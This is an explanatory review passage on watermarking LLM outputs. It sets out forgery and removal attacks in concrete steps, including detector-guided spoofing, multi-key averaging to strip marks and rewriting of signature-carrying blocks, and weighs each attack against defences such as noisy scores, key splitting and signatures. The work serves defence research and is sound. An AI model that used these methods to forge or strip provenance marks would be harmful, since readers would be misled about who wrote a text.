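A fragile mark breaks when anyone edits the text, so it can reveal an edit without any analysis of meaning. *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking* (2025) tests a mark of this kind on factual edits. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed up to six words in each text to introduce misinformation, and people who checked 50 of the results found clear misinformation in 90%. The method detected the edit in 81.4% of the texts with one changed token, 90.9% of those with two and 91.7% of those with three to nine. Each group had only 36 to 59 texts, but these results are much better evidence of a defence against the Turing forgery than the results for sentiment.

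However, such a method detects harmless edits as well as harmful ones, so correcting a date would trigger it just as falsifying one would. If the provider disowned every edited text, it would lose track of much honest use, and anyone could hide the model's involvement by changing a word. Pang and colleagues advise against treating a robust mark alone as proof of authenticity and suggest adding a fragile signature to it.

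The remaining option is to keep the robust mark and claim only that the model was involved, as Anthropic does. That claim is true of the false Turing biography. This is probably the safest response, because it doesn't rely on a detector that can recognise every harmful edit. But it doesn't identify who wrote the harmful sentence, and it protects the provider only if readers understand that limit.

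### Choosing tokens with the detector's help

Huang and colleagues point out that piggyback spoofing limits what a forger can say, because most of the text has to remain the provider's. A forger who can query the detector has more freedom. In detector-guided spoofing, the forger generates text with their own model and uses the detector's scores to choose the tokens. This requires neither watermarked text to learn from nor access to the provider's model.

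In the version Pang and colleagues tested, the forger's model proposes its three most likely next tokens at each step. The forger submits the text so far to the detector with each candidate added and keeps the one with the highest score. With Llama 2 as the forger's model, the detector flagged 98% of forgeries as watermarked for the green-list scheme and Unigram, and 85% for the scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues. The attack took about three queries per token, or roughly 600 for a 200-token text.

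Three candidates are enough because each gives the forger another chance of finding a green token. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, the chance that at least one of three is green is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. A 200-token forgery would then contain about 116 green tokens and score z ≈ 10.7, higher than the genuine text's score in the example.

Pang's team propose adding random noise to the score before the detector returns it. The idea comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a database without revealing whether any one person is in it. The noise should hide the effect of any one token on the score. At the end of a 200-token text, choosing a green token instead of a red one raises the score by only about 0.16. Noise with a standard deviation of about 1 would hide that difference but rarely push a genuine text's score from 9.8 to below 4.

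The detector computes the noise from the text and a secret key, so the same text always receives the same score. If the noise were different each time, the forger could submit the same text repeatedly and average out the noise. At the noise level the researchers chose, the success rate of the attack on the green-list scheme fell to 0%, while detection accuracy fell from 98.2% to 97.2%.

That 0% applies to a forger who keeps using the same procedure. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could still work out which tokens are green by substituting several at once, which changes the score by more than the noise can hide. They expect this to require many more queries, but did not measure how many. They also found the noise less effective against watermark removal. They therefore recommend combining the noise with limits on queries, identity checks and monitoring for unusual activity.

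A detector could also return only yes or no. This would make the token-by-token attack much harder to start, because every early draft would get a "no" and the forger could not tell which candidate token had helped. Near the threshold, however, a single token can change the answer. A forger could in principle edit a genuine marked text until it barely passed, then test tokens one at a time.

Researchers studied this kind of leak in other watermarks long before language models, as *VOW* (2026) recounts. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) describes how the same weakness helps attackers remove a watermark. If a code file has 10 to 30 places to alter, an attacker needs yes-or-no queries roughly in proportion to that number. The paper proposes letting only the provider run the detector, and also suggests rate limits and checks for near-duplicate queries.

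Restricted access of the kind Anthropic has chosen works against detector-guided spoofing for the same reason. With a limit of 50 queries a day, the 600 queries needed for a short forgery would take 12 days, and a long series of texts that differ by one word would be easy to notice. To notice it, however, the provider has to read what people submit, which a newspaper checking a confidential document may not want. VOW hides the submitted text from the detection service to protect such users, but the service then cannot recognise related queries.

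## Watermarks designed to resist forgery

Keeping the detector private does not stop forgers who learn from watermarked text or edit it, so researchers have also tried to change the watermark itself. Some designs make the existing kind of watermark harder to learn. Others let outsiders check a text without being able to watermark one, or add a second watermark that breaks when someone edits the text.

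### More keys and wider contexts

If the provider switches between several keys, a token that is green under one key is often red under others, so the frequency differences that the counting attack relies on partly cancel out. Pang and colleagues tested this defence on the green-list scheme with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Their forger applied the method of Jovanović's team to 2.2 million tokens of marked text. The detector used the highest score under any key, with thresholds set to keep the false positive rate below 0.1%. The share of forgeries that passed as watermarked fell from 91% with one key to 13% with three, and almost none passed with more than seven.

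The same cancelling also helps an attacker remove the mark. The attacker can send the model the same unfinished sentence many times, note the next token each time, and pick one in proportion to how often it appeared. Averaged over enough keys, these frequencies approach the unmarked model's probabilities, so text built this way carries little watermark. The attack succeeded 36% of the time with three keys and more than 97% of the time with more than seven. Pang's team found no number of keys that stopped both attacks, and they recommend limiting how often customers can query the model.

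A provider that worries mainly about forgery may still find the tradeoff worthwhile, because removal is already easy. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), Milis, Sander and colleagues had a small model paraphrase marked texts without access to a detector. This removed the mark from 70–95% of them, depending on the scheme.

In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) have the provider draw one of several keys at random for each answer and accept a text as genuine only if it carries the mark of exactly one key. Suppose a forger has learned the green lists of three keys but can't tell which list belongs to which key, and writes 200 tokens that are each green under one of the three. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a third of the tokens will be green under each key by design, and a quarter of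 the rest by chance. That makes about 100 green tokens and z ≈ 8.2 under all three keys, whereas a genuine text would score that high under only one. The rule fails if the forger can sort the collected answers by key. It also doesn't stop piggyback spoofing, because an edited genuine answer still carries exactly one mark.

An older defence is to widen the context, which researchers have usually described as making forgery harder but removal easier. Jovanović's team objected that a forger who has learned the watermark's rules can also use them to remove it, so a provider that chooses a narrow context to resist removal may end up protected against neither attack.

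Context width alone does not determine how hard a watermark is to learn. The counting attack often succeeded against green-list watermarks with three-token contexts. But when Milis and colleagues ran learning attacks against TextSeal, a distortion-free watermark from Meta, most forgeries passed with a two-token context and at most 3% passed with a three-token context.

### Separate networks for marking and checking

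None of these changes lets the public check a text for a watermark, because anyone who holds an ordinary watermark key can also use it to write marked text. In *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023) try to separate checking marked text from writing it by using two neural networks.

The provider keeps the generation network secret. This network takes a window of five tokens, ending with a candidate for the next position, and classifies that candidate as green or not. The provider then adds a bonus to the logits of the green candidates, as in the ordinary scheme. The provider publishes the detection network, which takes a whole text and classifies it as watermarked or not. To train the detection network, the researchers generated 10,000 random token sequences and labelled each one by counting its green tokens with the generation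 network.

Both networks use the same embedding layers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and stay fixed while the detector trains. Without this sharing, the detector's F1 score, which combines missed marks and false alarms into one figure out of 100, fell by 72 points on average. With it, the score was 97.5–99.8 on three small models, compared with 98.5–100 for a detector that counts green tokens directly. However, the detector network wrongly flagged 0.1–1.2% of human texts, which is a high rate for a tool that anybody could use to accuse a provider.

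Liu and colleagues argue that a forger can't easily use the detector to infer which tokens are green. The provider can label every token and add up the results, but the forger gets only one answer for perhaps 200 tokens. In one attack, the researchers trained a substitute generation network on 10,000 random sequences labelled by the public detector, but its accuracy fell to that of random guessing as the window widened. In another, they counted which tokens followed the 181 most common prefixes, much as Sadasivan's team had done, and this worked only for small windows.

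These tests measure how hard the mark is to forge, but they don't prove that it is hard. A proof would show that anyone who could forge the mark could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Liu's team give a plausible reason to expect forgery to be hard and report two attacks that failed, but they did not try distillation or counting with partial contexts, which have both succeeded against other marks.

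Their definition of a broken watermark is also narrow. It requires the attacker to learn the generation rule, but a forger only needs a text that passes detection. The researchers considered an attacker who keeps changing the last token and watches the detector's confidence. To make this harder, the scheme treats the text as a loop, so that the colours of the first four tokens depend partly on the last ones. Changing the final token then affects five labels at once, and the attacker can't easily tell which tokens are green. Detector-guided spoofing doesn't require that knowledge, and with a published network the forger can do it on their own computer, where query limits don't apply. Liu's team did not test this attack, but nothing in the design seems to prevent it.

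### Publishing half of the key

Milis and colleagues measured how much a detector's feedback helps a forger. Their forger took human answers to questions and either rewrote them with a small model or replaced 10% of the words. With no detector, or one that answered only yes or no, at most 1.1% of the forgeries passed. When the detector gave a score for every token, up to 79% passed with a green-list watermark and 56% with a distortion-free one. A detector that reports only a p-value for the whole text is almost as useful to a forger, who can estimate a token's score by submitting the text with and without that token.

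They propose splitting the watermark between two keys. For each token, the provider's program picks one of the keys at random and uses it to apply the mark. The provider publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other secret. In genuine text, the evidence under the two keys should be about equal. A forger who follows the public detector raises only the public score, so the provider computes

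T = Σ (public score − private score)

over all tokens. It then randomly flips the signs of the individual differences many times and adds them up again. If hardly any of these sums is as large as T, the provider treats the text as forged.

A forger who knows about this test can try to barely exceed the public threshold. By replacing up to 20% of the words, the forger fooled the public detector more than 99% of the time. At the forger's best setting, 45% of the forgeries also passed both of the provider's private checks. The split therefore mainly helps the provider's own investigation. A journalist with only the public detector would see nearly all these forgeries pass, and would have to trust the provider's claim that the private key gives a different result. The balance test also misses learned forgeries and small edits to genuine text, because they affect both keys alike.

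### Hiding a digital signature in the text

Cryptographers have long had a way to let people check a message without being able to mark one. In a digital signature, the signer uses a secret key to compute a string of bits from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the string belongs to that message. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, hide such a signature in the model's answer:

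1. The model writes a short opening in the usual way.
2. The program computes a hash of the opening, a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if the text changes at all, and signs it. The signature is 328 bits long.
3. The program can add redundant bits to correct a few errors. It then combines the result with a second hash of the opening, which makes the bits look random.
4. The model writes a block of, say, 16 characters. If the hash of the block gives the next bit of the signature, the program keeps the block. Otherwise it discards the block and the model tries again. This is called rejection sampling.
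5. After the last bit, anyone can recompute the hashes, read off the signature and verify it with the public key.

Each attempt has about an even chance of giving the right bit, so the program needs about two attempts per block. At one bit per block, it generates about 10,500 characters to produce 328 blocks of 16 characters, or 5,248 characters of text. In the experiments, one signature took up about 1,000 tokens with 16-character blocks and 2,000 with 32-character blocks. The European Commission's Code applies to texts longer than 200 tokens, so many of the texts it covers would be too short to hold a signature. The loss in quality appears small, since GPT-4 Turbo rated marked and unmarked answers from a 7-billion-parameter model similarly.

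Fairoze and colleagues prove that a text can pass only if it contains a stretch of genuine marked text at least as long as the signed opening. They show that anyone who could get around this requirement could also forge ordinary digital signatures, assuming that the hash functions behave like random functions. The guarantee holds even if the forger has the public key and a large collection of marked answers, so it rules out the learning attacks that worked against statistical marks.

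But the guarantee protects only the opening of the text, which is all the signature covers. In the experiments, the opening was 16 or 32 characters long, and the thousand or more tokens after it only carried the bits. The paper's appendix describes an attacker who keeps the opening and replaces the rest, block by block, with new text that gives the same bits. To make this harder, the researchers make each hash depend on all the earlier blocks, so that nobody can replace one block independently of the others.

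That doesn't appear to stop a forger who rewrites all the blocks in order. The hash functions are public, and the forger needs about two attempts per block, the same as the provider. The forger would end up with about a thousand tokens of their own text after 16 genuine characters. This is consistent with the theorem, because the forger copied the opening. A longer opening would protect more of the text, but not the part that carries the signature.

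An honest edit can easily destroy the mark. Changing one character of the opening invalidates the signature, and changing an early block scrambles the bits read from all the later ones. The error correction in the experiments could repair only two errors. A long text can hold several signatures, and the detector accepts the text if at least one is intact. This makes the mark somewhat more robust, but it also lets a forger add a libellous paragraph to a signed passage, unless the detector shows which passage the signature covers.

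### Signatures that tolerate edits

Some of the same researchers later looked for a public mark for images that is both robust and unforgeable. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the provider signs an embedding of the image, which should hardly change when somebody edits the image lightly. The image carries the embedding and the signature, and the detector checks that the signature is valid and that the embedding still matches the image. The researchers proved that the scheme works if nobody can find two different images with matching embeddings.

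Current embedding models don't meet that condition. When the researchers changed each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, one leading model's AUROC at recognising copies fell from 98.6% to 5.7%. A text version would need an embedding that ignores harmless rewording but that no attacker can fool, and the sentiment-based network described earlier is far from meeting that requirement.

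Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, avoid neural embeddings by measuring closeness as the number of substituted symbols. Their special hash makes it possible to check whether two blocks of text differ in only a few places. The program divides the answer into blocks, and each block carries a signed hash of the one before it, so the signatures protect every block except the last. Under stated cryptographic assumptions, they prove that a sufficiently long text passes if its blocks are close to consecutive blocks of a genuine answer, and only if all of them, except possibly the last, are.

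The scheme can be both robust and unforgeable because its definition of forgery excludes lightly edited answers. The false biography of Alan Turing would therefore pass. But one version of the scheme can also recover the original passage, so a reader could see that the model had written 1912 and judge whether the change matters. This makes it more useful against piggyback spoofing than a score.

The work is theoretical, and several problems would have to be solved before it could be used. The proof covers substitutions but not insertions, and one inserted word would shift all the later blocks. The publicly checkable version tolerates a smaller share of errors as the blocks get longer. Every block has to carry a hash as well as a signature, so the texts would probably have to be even longer than those of Fairoze's team.

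### Pairing a robust mark with a fragile one

Bileve, a scheme that Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, combines a signature with a statistical mark, much as Pang's team recommend. It signs the opening tokens and writes the signature into the tokens that follow, which also carry a coarser signal that survives editing. A valid signature indicates that the signed text is unaltered. If the signature fails but the coarse signal remains, the text probably came from the model and somebody has changed it. If both are missing, the detector has no evidence that the model was involved.

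Feng and colleagues ran Bileve's official program with its default settings on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and the signature failed on 91.1% of unedited texts. Bileve signs the numbers that identify the tokens, but the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so when the detector splits the text again, it may get different numbers from those the model produced. When Feng's team gave the detector the original numbers, every text passed. They also found that the signature covered only the first 44 tokens, leaving the next 512, which carried the signature's bits, unprotected. The scheme by Fairoze's team has the same gap.

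Bileve also made the writing worse. Its text had a perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, of 62, compared with 10 for the rival scheme designed by Feng's team. These figures come from a competitor that used default settings, and tuning might improve the quality. The evidence for the tokenisation failure is stronger because the test with the original numbers isolates the cause.

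The rival scheme, Cocktail, replaces the signature with a second statistical mark and keeps both keys secret. The green lists of the robust mark depend on one preceding token, and those of the fragile mark on the entire preceding text. To avoid Bileve's problem, Cocktail computes these contexts from the text as people read it, after removing invisible characters and replacing look-alike letters. The program adjusts the model's probabilities in 30 rounds, each of which serves one of the two marks. In each round, about half the vocabulary is green, and a token's probability p becomes

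p′ = p(1 + g − q)

where g is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and q is the total probability of all green tokens. If q is 0.5, green tokens become 1.5 times as likely and red ones half as likely. Averaged over random lists, each token keeps its original probability.

An edit disturbs the robust mark only around the changed word but disturbs the fragile mark in all the text after it. The detector returns "Intact" if both scores are high, "Tampered" if only the robust score is high, and "No-Watermark" if the robust score is low. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of intact texts, Cocktail caught 89.5–100% of altered texts.

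Those alterations were fairly large. Feng's team replaced 5–10% of a text's tokens at random or changed 5–30% of its words to reverse its sentiment. A single false fact is harder to catch, especially near the end. In one example, an intact text had a fragile score of 9.6. Changing a word halfway through should cut such a score to about 4.8, but a change in the last tenth would leave it at 8.7 or more. Cocktail would therefore probably catch the false birth year at the start of the Turing biography but could miss "musicology" near the end. Feng's team acknowledges this weakness and suggests scoring the end of a text separately.

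Cocktail's resistance to learned forgeries is neither proved nor measured. Its robust mark has a context of only one token, which makes it relatively easy to learn. Feng's team argue that a forger could not learn the fragile mark as well, so the detector would label the forgery "Tampered". But that label still attributes the text to the provider's model and implies that somebody changed it, even though the model wrote none of it.
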